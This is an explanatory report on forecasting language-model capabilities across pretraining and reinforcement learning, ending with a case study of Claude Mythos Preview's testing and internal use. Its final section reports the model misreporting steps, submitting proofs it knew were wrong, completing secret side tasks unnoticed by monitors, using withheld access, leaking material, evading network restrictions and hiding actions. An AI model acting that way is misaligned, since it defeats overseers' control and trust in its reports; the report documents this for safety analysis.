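The data can matter a great deal too. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, describe a model with 1.9 billion weights from the Chinese video company Bilibili. They took a single checkpoint and ran the decay twice. Both runs used more books, papers and encyclopedias than before, and in one of them 7% of the text was instruction data, which consists of requests with good answers. Scores rose sharply in both runs, but the instruction data made a large further difference:

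| Test | Without instruction data | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

Training on a modest amount of text at the very end of pretraining more than doubled the model's maths score but made it worse at something else. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format of test questions rather than new ability. Li and colleagues published both versions of the model partly so that people could judge this for themselves.

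Other late additions raise scores much less. Nvidia trained a nearly finished smaller model on another 100 billion tokens, of which 1 billion were synthetic multiple-choice questions with explanations. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the model's MMLU score rose only from 77.22 to 77.51. Its score on a 30-problem competition maths test rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, a difference of one problem.

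*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) shows why measuring the gain from decay and the gain from new data separately, then adding them together, can give the wrong total. In more than 250 runs, partly trained models received a fixed amount of specialised text, mostly mathematics, at different times. When the learning rate fell throughout this stage of training, the models learned the mathematics better if it arrived early, mixed with ordinary web text, but when the rate stayed constant, it was better to save all the mathematics for the end. A team that tested its data plan at a constant rate could therefore pick the wrong plan for the real run.

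The best results came from starting the decay well after the new text was introduced. For the main model, with a fixed share of mathematics in the mix, the ideal decay covered the last 40% of the period when the model saw the new text. Nvidia started both changes at 20 trillion tokens. These small experiments suggest that may not be ideal, though nobody has repeated them at anything like that size.

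Comparisons between other training choices seem more reliable. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranked eight ways of training a small model on repeated text, before and after decay. The order stayed the same except that the method ranked second to last before decay moved up one place, with its loss falling from 3.995 to 3.909. So a developer can often tell from mid-run checkpoints which of two methods is better, even if it can't tell how good the final model will be.

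### Data that the developer has not chosen yet

LLM-jp did not have all its data ready when pretraining began. Pretraining takes so long that new datasets come out in the meantime, so Liu and colleagues decided to keep improving the collection while the model trained. They considered five changes for the second phase. To test them, they trained a checkpoint saved after 3.8 trillion tokens on eight combinations of the changes, for about 210 billion tokens each. The tests used about 1.7 trillion tokens in total, four times as many as the two early trial endings.

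Only one change, adding a large new collection of mathematical web pages, made a clear difference, and only on one of the two sets of tests. The team adopted it, along with a bigger collection of code. Tests of the model at 2 trillion tokens could not have reflected these additions, because the team had not yet decided to make them.

After the second phase, LLM-jp added an intermediate stage of about 1.3 trillion tokens, half of them from a new collection made up largely of questions and answers. LLM-jp raised the learning rate back to half its earlier peak and kept it there until a final decay. The GSM8K score jumped at the start of this stage, declined later and recovered in post-training. Liu and colleagues suspect that the model had temporarily adapted to the new text and had not lost its mathematical ability. That seems plausible, but a tester who looked only at the low point would have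 reported that the model was getting worse at maths.

### Averaging checkpoints in Nemotron 3 Super

Nvidia's model is much larger than LLM-jp's, with 120 billion weights, of which it uses about 12 billion for each token. Nvidia pretrained it on 25 trillion tokens, keeping the learning rate constant from shortly after the start until 20 trillion tokens and then lowering it over the last 5 trillion.

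Trial decays at this scale take a lot of computing. Nvidia estimates that a schedule like its own might need two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of 0.5 trillion, for a total of 4 trillion tokens, or 16% of the computing for pretraining. Marin used less computing on an earlier model with 8 billion weights by making its decays very short. For the first 200,000 steps, it lowered the learning rate for 1,000 steps in every 10,000 to check the model's progress.

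Nvidia found a method that takes even less compute. It averaged several recent checkpoints, weight by weight. If the model is bouncing between the sides of the valley, the average of its recent positions should be closer to the river than any one of them.

A little algebra shows why this resembles a decay. Suppose the oldest of four checkpoints has weights A, and the model then makes three updates, u₁, u₂ and u₃. The four checkpoints are A, A + u₁, A + u₁ + u₂ and A + u₁ + u₂ + u₃. Their average is:

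A + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

Each update counts for less than the one before, just as if the learning rate had been falling. A developer can imitate other decay curves by weighting the checkpoints unequally, and Nvidia imitated the curve it planned to use. The match is not exact, because the smaller steps of a real decay would have led to slightly different parameters, and so to different updates from then on.

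Nvidia saved a checkpoint every 25 billion tokens. Each time, it averaged the checkpoints from the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens and kept the average that scored best on 12 tests. While the learning rate was constant, this average consistently scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest checkpoint. The gap narrowed as the learning rate decayed, and by 25 trillion tokens the two were almost level. This is what should happen if averaging and decay remove the same noise.

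The averaged score may not be a reliable forecast of the final one. Choosing the best of three averages by their test scores biases the result slightly upward. Averaging also seems to imitate short decays better than long ones. On a smaller model, Nvidia found that averaging did better than a real decay of about 500 billion tokens, but not better than one of 1 trillion or 1.5 trillion.

A bigger limitation is that the average contains only what the model has already learned. An average taken at 19 trillion tokens estimates how good the model would be if Nvidia stopped training there, without the 5 trillion tokens of better data still to come. Even so, averaging takes very little compute, so a company that tests its model for dangerous abilities partway through pretraining has little excuse for testing only the latest checkpoint. Nvidia used averaging for the final pretrained model, which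 is an average over 500 billion tokens.

### Forecasting a run from its own history

A developer could also extrapolate from a run's progress so far. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, tried this with TabPFN, a general-purpose program for predicting numbers in tables. They gave it records of many past training runs and used it to predict what would happen in new ones.

They tested forecasts based on a run's own history only for loss. For seven of Marin's larger Delphi models, they first predicted the loss from the records of 81 smaller runs, then added data from the first 20% of each model's own run. This reduced the average error over the rest of the run by 56%, from 0.058 to 0.025, but it improved the forecast for only four of the seven models and made it worse for the other three.

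Using more of the run did not make the remaining forecasts more accurate. With 80% of the run available, the average error was 0.039, even though much less was left to predict. All these runs end with a decay, so the last part is probably the hardest to extrapolate.

Li and Liu also forecast the loss of a model that was still training, which is a much better test. Marin was pretraining the model, which has about 535 billion weights. On 25 August 2026, with 3.84% of the run complete, Li and Liu fixed their forecast for the rest. Over the next 14 measurements, its average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for Marin's own scaling law, which used no results from the run. The last of those measurements came at 14.61% of the run, so the forecast for the end remains untested. They predicted a final loss of 2.03, with a 90% range from 1.85 to 2.46. The loss was already 2.25 at the last measurement,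 so the range includes final losses worse than that.

For test scores, Li and Liu relied on the records of smaller models and used nothing from the run they were predicting. They forecast the average of ten standard tests:

| Models forecast | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Sizes included in the records | 0.64 |
| 750 million weights | 0.78 |
| 1 billion weights | 2.46 |

The largest models in the records had 530 million weights, so the error roughly quadrupled at less than twice that size. Forecasts for the biggest models were 2.44 points too low on average, which accounts for nearly all of the error. Most of those models scored higher than any final result in the original records, so TabPFN had no examples of such scores to learn from. A company training its most capable model yet would also lack such examples, and if it used this method, it should expect the model to score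 higher than forecast.

Forecasting from a run's earlier scores, as the neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does, assumes that the run will continue more or less as before, which is not always true. Bilibili's model scored about 26 on MMLU, close to random guessing, for its first trillion tokens. Its score then rose to about 33 over the next 200 billion, although the data mixture and learning rate had not changed. Li and colleagues could not explain the jump. A forecast based on the first trillion tokens would probably have been flat.

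### What a developer can know before the end

Well before pretraining ends, these methods give a developer a fair idea of how its model compares with earlier ones on familiar tests. Nvidia's twelve tests cover general knowledge, maths, short programs, reading and common sense. LLM-jp's tests cover similar subjects in Japanese and English. As with forecasts from small models, a developer can learn little from these scores about the individual abilities that laws tend to concern.

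Trial endings and averages are more useful here than forecasts because they produce a model that the developer can test on anything. LLM-jp had its first such model after a fifth of pretraining. A company worried about a particular country's rule could briefly post-train such a model and test it against that rule, though the remaining training and the late data might still add an ability that the early model lacks.

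Some legal questions don't depend on the model's abilities. To comply with Japanese copyright law, LLM-jp checked each dataset's licence and how its creators had compiled it, and left out the datasets that failed. It could do this before using any of the data, without knowing how capable the model would be.

Post-training can also cancel a gain made earlier. In LLM-jp's trials for the intermediate stage, a science dataset clearly raised scores on one set of tests, but the benefit disappeared after the team trained the models on example answers. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that a model can perform better after such training if the developer skips learning rate decay.

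## DeepSeek-R1: gains made after pretraining

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's scores far more than the last weeks of pretraining do. This became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and a related experimental model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek built both on a model it had already pretrained. For R1-Zero, it skipped the usual step of giving the model good answers to imitate, so the whole improvement came from reinforcement learning.

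DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model got 15.6% of single attempts right at the start of training and 77.9% at the end. When DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, the final score was 86.7%, well above the human average.

### How the training worked

At each training step, R1-Zero received 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic, and wrote 16 answers to each. The answers differed because a language model picks each word partly at random. A program then compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code on a set of tests. R1-Zero earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because in long training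 runs a model can learn to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem.

Next, the training program compared the 16 attempts at each question with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Ignoring the formatting reward, suppose that 4 attempts are right and earn 1 each, while 12 are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the weights to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less. It also limits how much a single update can change the model, and applies a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model.

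If all 16 attempts are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that question. The method therefore works only if the model answers correctly at least occasionally.

DeepSeek repeated this process for 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Nobody showed the model how to check its work, but its answers grew longer, and it increasingly went back over its reasoning and tried other approaches. At step 8,200, nearly four fifths of the way through, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, so a test at step 8,000 would have missed the gain.

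These gains took little computing compared with pretraining. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of what pretraining had used. At the $2 an hour assumed for Olmo, that is about $200,000. Companies soon used much more computing at this stage. The paper cites a more than tenfold increase from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar one from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4.

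R1-Zero also tended to mix English and Chinese within one answer, which DeepSeek did not want. When the company trained R1, it added a reward that rose with the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

DeepSeek says R1-Zero developed its reasoning strategies by itself. Other researchers think pretrained models can already solve most of the same problems, but only rarely. The disagreement matters for planning because a developer could give the pretrained model many tries and discover a rare ability before reinforcement learning starts.

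If a model solves a problem with probability p on one try, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Researchers call the average of this over a whole test pass@k. Here is an invented test with only two problems:

| | Pretrained model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one try | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one try | 5% | 0% |
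| Average score with one try | 5% | 30% |
| Average score with 100 tries | 99% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made this model six times better for someone who wants one answer. But given 100 tries, the pretrained model almost always solves both problems, while the model trained with reinforcement learning solves only A.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found the same pattern in real models with up to 32 billion weights. The versions that had gone through reinforcement learning did better with one try at each problem, but the versions without it caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of maths questions, the largest pretrained model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than the version that had gone through reinforcement learning.

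A model given many tries may also guess a correct number by chance, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning in the pretrained model's rarest successes on GSM8K, the school maths problems. The model had solved 25 of these problems in fewer than 5% of its tries, and for 24 of them, at least one successful try contained valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, did not give models new ways of reasoning, but that training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers could.

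Newer work on mathematics mostly agrees with them. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), researchers picked out 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When they let the original model try each problem 64 times, it solved all 29. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives results for a model with 14 billion weights, whose single-try score rose by 2.1 percentage points while its 64-try score fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. (Those percentages are what 20 and 19 problems out of 30 would give, so the fall may amount to a single problem.)

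The best recent evidence against Yue and colleagues' view comes from tasks that the original model could hardly do. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a pretrained Qwen model with 14 billion weights, trained it further on mathematics, and tested it on BoxNet, a planning puzzle. Its single-try score rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of puzzles it could solve within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. In most of their other comparisons, especially in mathematics, the single-try score rose and the 1,024-try score fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

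*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites another 2026 result in which reinforcement learning on tasks with many rounds of action enabled agents to do things the original model could not. Laws about dangerous abilities often concern such tasks, so this result may matter more than results from school maths.

Some apparent gains in many-try success come from how researchers prompt the model. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a model that seemed to solve more problems after reinforcement learning when researchers used a prompt that suppressed its long reasoning. When they let the original model reason at length, its many-try scores were close to the trained model's.

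Cheng and colleagues point out that even a real rise in success over many tries does not prove that the model has learned a new strategy. A model that uses the right strategy once in 10,000 tries has about a 10% chance of succeeding within 1,024 tries. If training makes the strategy a hundred times more common, success within 1,024 tries becomes almost certain, so an ability the model already had looks new.

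*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines this more directly using chess, where researchers can calculate the probability a model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes lifted a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. These effects partly cancelled out, and in the larger models success within 16 tries hardly changed. All the models were small, with at most a billion weights.

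Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question has no general answer, because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do. If the model occasionally produces complete solutions, training makes them frequent. If it can carry out every step but can't put the steps together, it might learn to combine them. If it can't do some of the steps, it probably needs more pretraining or good examples first.

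Qu tested the middle case on three small language models with artificial tasks. Some checkpoints could do every step reliably but did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. DeepSeek's formula predicts this, since a model learns nothing from a group of 16 failures. After a modest amount of training on examples of combined steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. A small change in the examples given beforehand can therefore determine whether an ability appears at all.

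Qu's account seems the most plausible, and it gives developers a practical test. Before reinforcement learning, a developer can have the pretrained model try a task the developer is worried about many times. If the model succeeds even once in a thousand tries, the developer should expect that training could make the ability reliable. Even if it never succeeds, training might still produce the ability, because the model may be able to do each step separately.

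Such a test is cheap for school maths but not for the abilities that governments worry about. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a thousand tries at a simulated hacking exercise would cost $3 million to $5 million. The test also requires an automatic way to recognise success, which exists for a maths answer or a break-in but not for, say, the quality of legal advice.

The increase in reliability can matter whichever side is right about where the ability came from. A user who asks one question gets far more from a model that is right 78% of the time than from one that is right 16% of the time. But a criminal who can check the results automatically may already find the weaker model useful, since he can run it a hundred times and keep an answer that works.

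### Why the best pretrained model may not become the best finished one

Developers usually judge a pretrained model by its loss and its scores on standard tests. Several studies from 2026 found that these measures can lead them to choose the wrong model.

*No Second Run* (2026) describes how the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI pretrained a model with 30 billion weights. The team took 23 checkpoints and trained each one briefly on example answers, to see how good it would be after post-training. Between about 4 and 7 trillion tokens, the average score of the untreated checkpoints stayed near 61, so pretraining seemed to have stopped helping. After the brief post-training, the scores over the same period rose from 65.3 to 66.8. A developer that looked only at the first set of scores might have ended the run too early. (The two sets of scores come from different tests, so only the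 trends are comparable.)

The ranking of the checkpoints also changed after post-training. Among the 13 earlier checkpoints, the one that had scored best came third, and the one that had been sixth came first. The rank correlation between the scores before and after post-training was 0.80 for these 13 and 0.44 for the 10 later ones. Some of the reordering is probably noise, because the later checkpoints had very similar scores and the team post-trained each checkpoint only once.

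Models can also learn at different rates, so the one with the better early score may not finish ahead. The team trained its own model and an Alibaba model of the same size on the same examples of using software tools. At the first measurement, the team's model scored 31.3 on a test of this skill and Alibaba's scored 40.0. But the team's model gained 8.6 points for every tenfold increase in training, compared with 3.3 for Alibaba's, and finished ahead, at 48.7 to 46.3.

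On a harder test of repairing real software, Alibaba's model scored zero at the first three measurements and reached 8.8 by the end, while the team's model rose from 27.0 to 43.4. The team's pretraining data included more than 100 billion tokens of recorded agent work, which may explain much of the difference. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they show only that further training on examples can change how models rank.

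Some pretraining settings improve the pretrained model but make the finished one worse. Lowering the learning rate at the end of pretraining, which produced the late jump in LLM-jp-4's scores, may be one of them. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared several learning-rate schedules on models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. After pretraining, the 8-billion-weight model with a constant rate had clearly worse loss, and its average test score was 0.8 points below that of the best model with a lowered rate. After further training on example answers, it scored 1.1 points above the best of the others. The 1-billion-weight model with a constant rate went from 1.7 points behind to 0.3 ahead.

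The researchers think that decay settles a model into a narrow low point, where even small changes to the weights raise the loss, so the model adapts less well to new training. Training without decay had only a small advantage on three tests, which is not yet a strong reason to give up decay. But the finding does mean that a jump in scores at the end of pretraining may partly disappear later.

Weight decay, despite its name, is a different setting. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which keeps the weights from growing too large. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained the same models with different amounts of it and then trained them further on reasoning tasks. The usual value is 0.1. These were the best values they found:

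| Model | Lowest loss after pretraining | Best results after further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 design, 0.5 billion weights | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 1 billion weights | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 design, 4 billion weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion weights | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 design, 1 billion weights, seven times as much text | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five cases, a developer that chose the setting with the lowest loss would have had a worse finished model. The exception is the largest model, so it isn't clear that this also happens at commercial scale.

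These two studies also did not include reinforcement learning. Qu summarises earlier work by Kang and colleagues that did. In that work, models that scored higher than others before reinforcement learning sometimes scored lower than them afterwards. Success within a large number of tries predicted the final result much better than the earlier scores did, as one would expect if reinforcement learning mainly makes rare successes common.

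### Forecasting the gains

Reinforcement learning may still be predictable once it is under way. Khatri and colleagues trained models on maths problems and fitted an S-shaped curve to their progress:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R is the share of attempts that are right after the developer has used an amount of computing C. R₀ is the share at the start, A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited training, M is the amount of computing needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In an invented example, a model starts at 30%, has a ceiling of 60%, and reaches the halfway point after 10,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 1. It scores 45% at 10,000 GPU-hours, 52.5% at 30,000 and 57% at 90,000, so the second tripling of computing adds less than the first.

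In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion weights, then continued to 100,000, as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's run had used, but on newer chips. The later scores closely followed the forecast. The researchers repeated the test on a larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and continuing to 45,000. From three repeats of a shorter run, they estimated the ceiling's margin of error at about 2 percentage points either way. This accuracy is impressive for a stage of training that many developers had regarded as unpredictable.

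The forecast holds only while the developer does not change the method. Calculating the model's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and allowing longer answers also raised it. A curve fitted to R1-Zero's first 8,000 steps would therefore probably have underestimated its scores after DeepSeek doubled the length limit. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods with better results in short runs have lower ceilings, so a developer should compare the fitted curves as well as the early scores.

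They measured success mainly on 1,000 maths problems held back from their training collection. They also got good fits for a mixture of maths and code, but left tasks in which a model acts as an agent to future work. A developer needs results from a substantial part of the run before it can fit the curve. The curve then gives some warning of the final score, but only after the expensive part of post-training has begun.

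In 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested such forecasts on a wider range of subjects. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the computing used. The forecasts were reliable for maths and for the average over all tests, but much less so for coding and planning. They also tried a simpler formula with no ceiling, in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas often fitted almost equally well. After that, one run kept improving as the simpler formula predicted, while the other levelled off. A developer could not have known from the early results alone which would happen.

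Shen and colleagues had the same difficulty with their chess models, because finding the ceiling reliably requires a run long enough to approach it. They used the simpler formula and also forecast the results of reinforcement learning from the pretrained model. Across different model sizes and amounts of training text, models with lower pretraining loss tended to perform better after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation had a strength of 0.93 with the least reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. A language model with a billion weights, trained on mathematics, showed a similar pattern across 14 checkpoints.

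This result can be reconciled with the findings on learning-rate decay and weight decay. Shen and colleagues kept the training method the same and varied model size and the amount of training, while the other two studies changed the method. Loss therefore seems to be a good guide when a developer makes a bigger version of a model it already knows how to train, and a worse one when it is choosing between methods. Frontier developers usually do both at once, so the chess result is less reassuring for them.

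These forecasts also cover only skills that the developer has chosen to train or test. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and one of Google's Gemma models on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but one improved while the other got worse on many tests of other subjects. A developer could therefore forecast a model's maths scores perfectly and still not know how the same training would affect an ability that a law covers, such as hacking. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got better at hacking as a by-product of general training.

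## Claude Mythos Preview: what was known in training, testing and use

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company gave access only to a small number of partners, who had to use it to defend computer systems. Anthropic also published several documents on how it had tested the model. They are the company's own account, but they show in unusual detail what a leading developer knew at each stage.

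### Six weeks from first use to limited release

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and risks, early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities. Anthropic was concerned enough that, for the first time, it arranged a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use a model widely. The model passed, and the first early version went into internal use on 24 February.

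Anthropic discovered the model's leap in hacking ability by testing it. Its security researchers describe findings made over about a month, probably mostly in March. Meanwhile, staff were using the model in their everyday work. It sometimes behaved recklessly, and Anthropic adjusted the model's training several times in response. The company announced the limited release 42 days after it first released the model internally.

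### Why general strength did not reveal the hacking skill

Anthropic had not set out to build a model that was good at hacking. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, the company's technical post, write: "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which help a model to exploit a flaw as well as to repair it. ("Explicitly" leaves some room, since a model trained on a great deal of code has presumably seen a great deal about security.)

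A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Its tests supported this, but Mythos Preview did far better on the same kinds of test:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% |
| Working attacks on flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
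| Complete takeovers of a program, from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software | 0 | 10 |

The formal version of the Firefox test has 250 attempts, which would make the new model's success rate about 72%. A working attack usually takes many steps, so the success rate can jump as GPT-3's arithmetic scores did. Based on the first row alone, a developer would have expected a moderate improvement. General scores can therefore give a developer reason to expect a sharp improvement in some difficult skill without showing which one.

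Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since repaired. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

Anthropic had also run out of hard tests. On one public set of hacking challenges, the model solved all 35 that Anthropic used, in every one of ten attempts. Carlini and colleagues therefore asked it to look for flaws that nobody knew about, because it couldn't have memorized those from its training data. But this takes so much work that a developer can't easily do it for every checkpoint. For one operating system, the team ran the model about a thousand times, at a cost of just under $20,000, and people then had to check the results.

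Outsiders could check little of this at first, because more than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed and Anthropic kept the details secret. Professional reviewers had examined 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. A forecaster could have predicted that models would keep getting better at hacking, and perhaps that one would reach this level within a year or so, but not that this particular model would.

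Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed its launch. If the two models did match, that supports the view that hacking skill comes with general progress. It's weaker evidence that the leap was small, because two models can both score near the top of an easy test and still differ a lot on harder work.

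### The capability index

To track general strength, Anthropic combines many test results into one number. Its index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, and it draws on scores from about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. The method is item response theory, which exam boards also use, and it places models and tests on a single scale. In its usual form:

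expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. A program finds the values that best fit all the known scores, so Anthropic can compare two models even if their scores come from different tests.

A test measures a model's capability most precisely when it is neither too easy nor too hard. If a is 1, a rise in a model's score from 50% to 51% raises the estimate of C by 0.04. A rise from 98% to 99% raises it by 0.70, nearly 18 times as much, so a few faulty questions can make a big difference at high scores. Most of Anthropic's tests were too easy for Mythos Preview. To get its error bars, Anthropic repeated the calculation 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the tests. Because so few of the tests were hard, the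 estimate for Mythos Preview depended heavily on which of them were in the sample, and its error bars were wide.

Anthropic also checked whether progress was speeding up. It plotted the scores of its successive best models over time, fitted a line that could bend at one earlier model, and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. A ratio of 1 would mean steady progress. Anthropic tried three places for the bend and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3.

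The range is wide because the later part of the line contains so few models. In a discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a reader quotes figures that Anthropic published with a later model. Up to Opus 4.6, the line rose by about 13.6 points a year, based on eight models, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. That is about five months of progress at the old rate. If the bend is at a model that was exactly on the old line, a rough calculation gives:

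| Time from the bend to Mythos Preview | Gain expected at the old rate | Actual gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |

So the same jump can look like a near doubling of the pace or almost a quadrupling.

Results from later models helped show which interpretation was right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, gives scores of 161.29 for Mythos 5 and 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Both scores were about equally far above the old trend, so progress had not sped up further. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concluded that Mythos Preview had been a one-time jump that moved the whole trend line upwards.

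By then, Anthropic had also recalculated the index with more tests and models, and Mythos 5's score had dropped to 159.46. That drop is bigger than the gap between Mythos 5 and the next model to top the index, Opus 5, which scored 160.73, so small differences in the index mean very little.

Anthropic says specific advances by its human researchers caused the jump. It interviewed the people involved to check that AI had not given them much help, but it keeps the details secret. If Anthropic is right, a forecast based only on earlier models would have been too low, because those models were built with the old methods.

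Anthropic also cannot use a model's index score as a forecast, because it has to test the model to calculate the score.

### What the 24-hour review missed

Before Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new model as soon as tests during training suggested a version was ready. For Mythos Preview, it gave access only to a small group of testers and kept the model out of tools such as Claude Code, which let a model run commands on a computer. Staff from several teams then ran about a dozen checks at once. They had another AI system play out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, replayed a week of real internal coding requests, and tried to persuade the model to steal its own weights, but it refused.

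The testers found no evidence of consistent hidden goals, but the model sometimes reported steps it had not carried out or submitted mathematical proofs it had identified as wrong. It was also better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Research leaders considered the findings and let internal use go ahead.

The worst behaviour appeared only afterwards, in internal use, where Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. Typically, the model ignored a restriction that kept it from finishing a difficult task. It used access that staff had deliberately withheld, made internal material public, or shut down other people's work along with the job it had been told to stop. In rare cases, it tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that the model was trying to complete its tasks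 by unacceptable means and had no separate aim.

The failure arose partly because long sessions are hard to imitate. An artificial scenario needs believable files, error messages and network connections that stay consistent over hours of work. The model may also realise that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs that it suspected this in about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

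Restricting access made the problem worse. A small group of testers can't produce as many kinds of task as a whole company, but Anthropic wanted to delay giving the whole company access. The replayed requests added variety, but people had written them for weaker models. Once staff trusted Mythos Preview, they gave it more freedom and watched it less closely. The 24-hour limit also encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

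Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning and found that the model had tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. At that rate, a sample of 300,000 episodes would include about 150 attempts. Anthropic had seen some loosely similar behaviour before it released the model internally, but it did not know whether the model would do the same in real work.

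Tests of the model's tendencies were also reassuring, with every version of Mythos Preview appearing safer than Opus 4.6 whenever Anthropic measured tendencies separately from capabilities. But separate tests can miss a risk that comes from the combination, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves and people give it more opportunities to do so.

In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published the same day as the system card, Anthropic admits to errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. For example, it checks training tasks for loopholes that would reward cheating, but it did not catch all of them in time. It judged that these errors were not a significant danger with this model, but that the same standard of care would be inadequate for much more capable ones. It also gave less weight than usual to its good experience with earlier models, because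 this model was so much more capable.

Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic also corrected its account of the safeguards. The revised version clarifies that one of the company's trials of the monitoring system covered a key component, not the full system.

### How many sessions would have been enough?

Suppose that a model does something alarming in one session out of 100,000. The chance that a single session looks normal is 0.99999, so the chance that n sessions all look normal is 0.99999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, testers need to bring that down to 5%:

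0.99999ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,572

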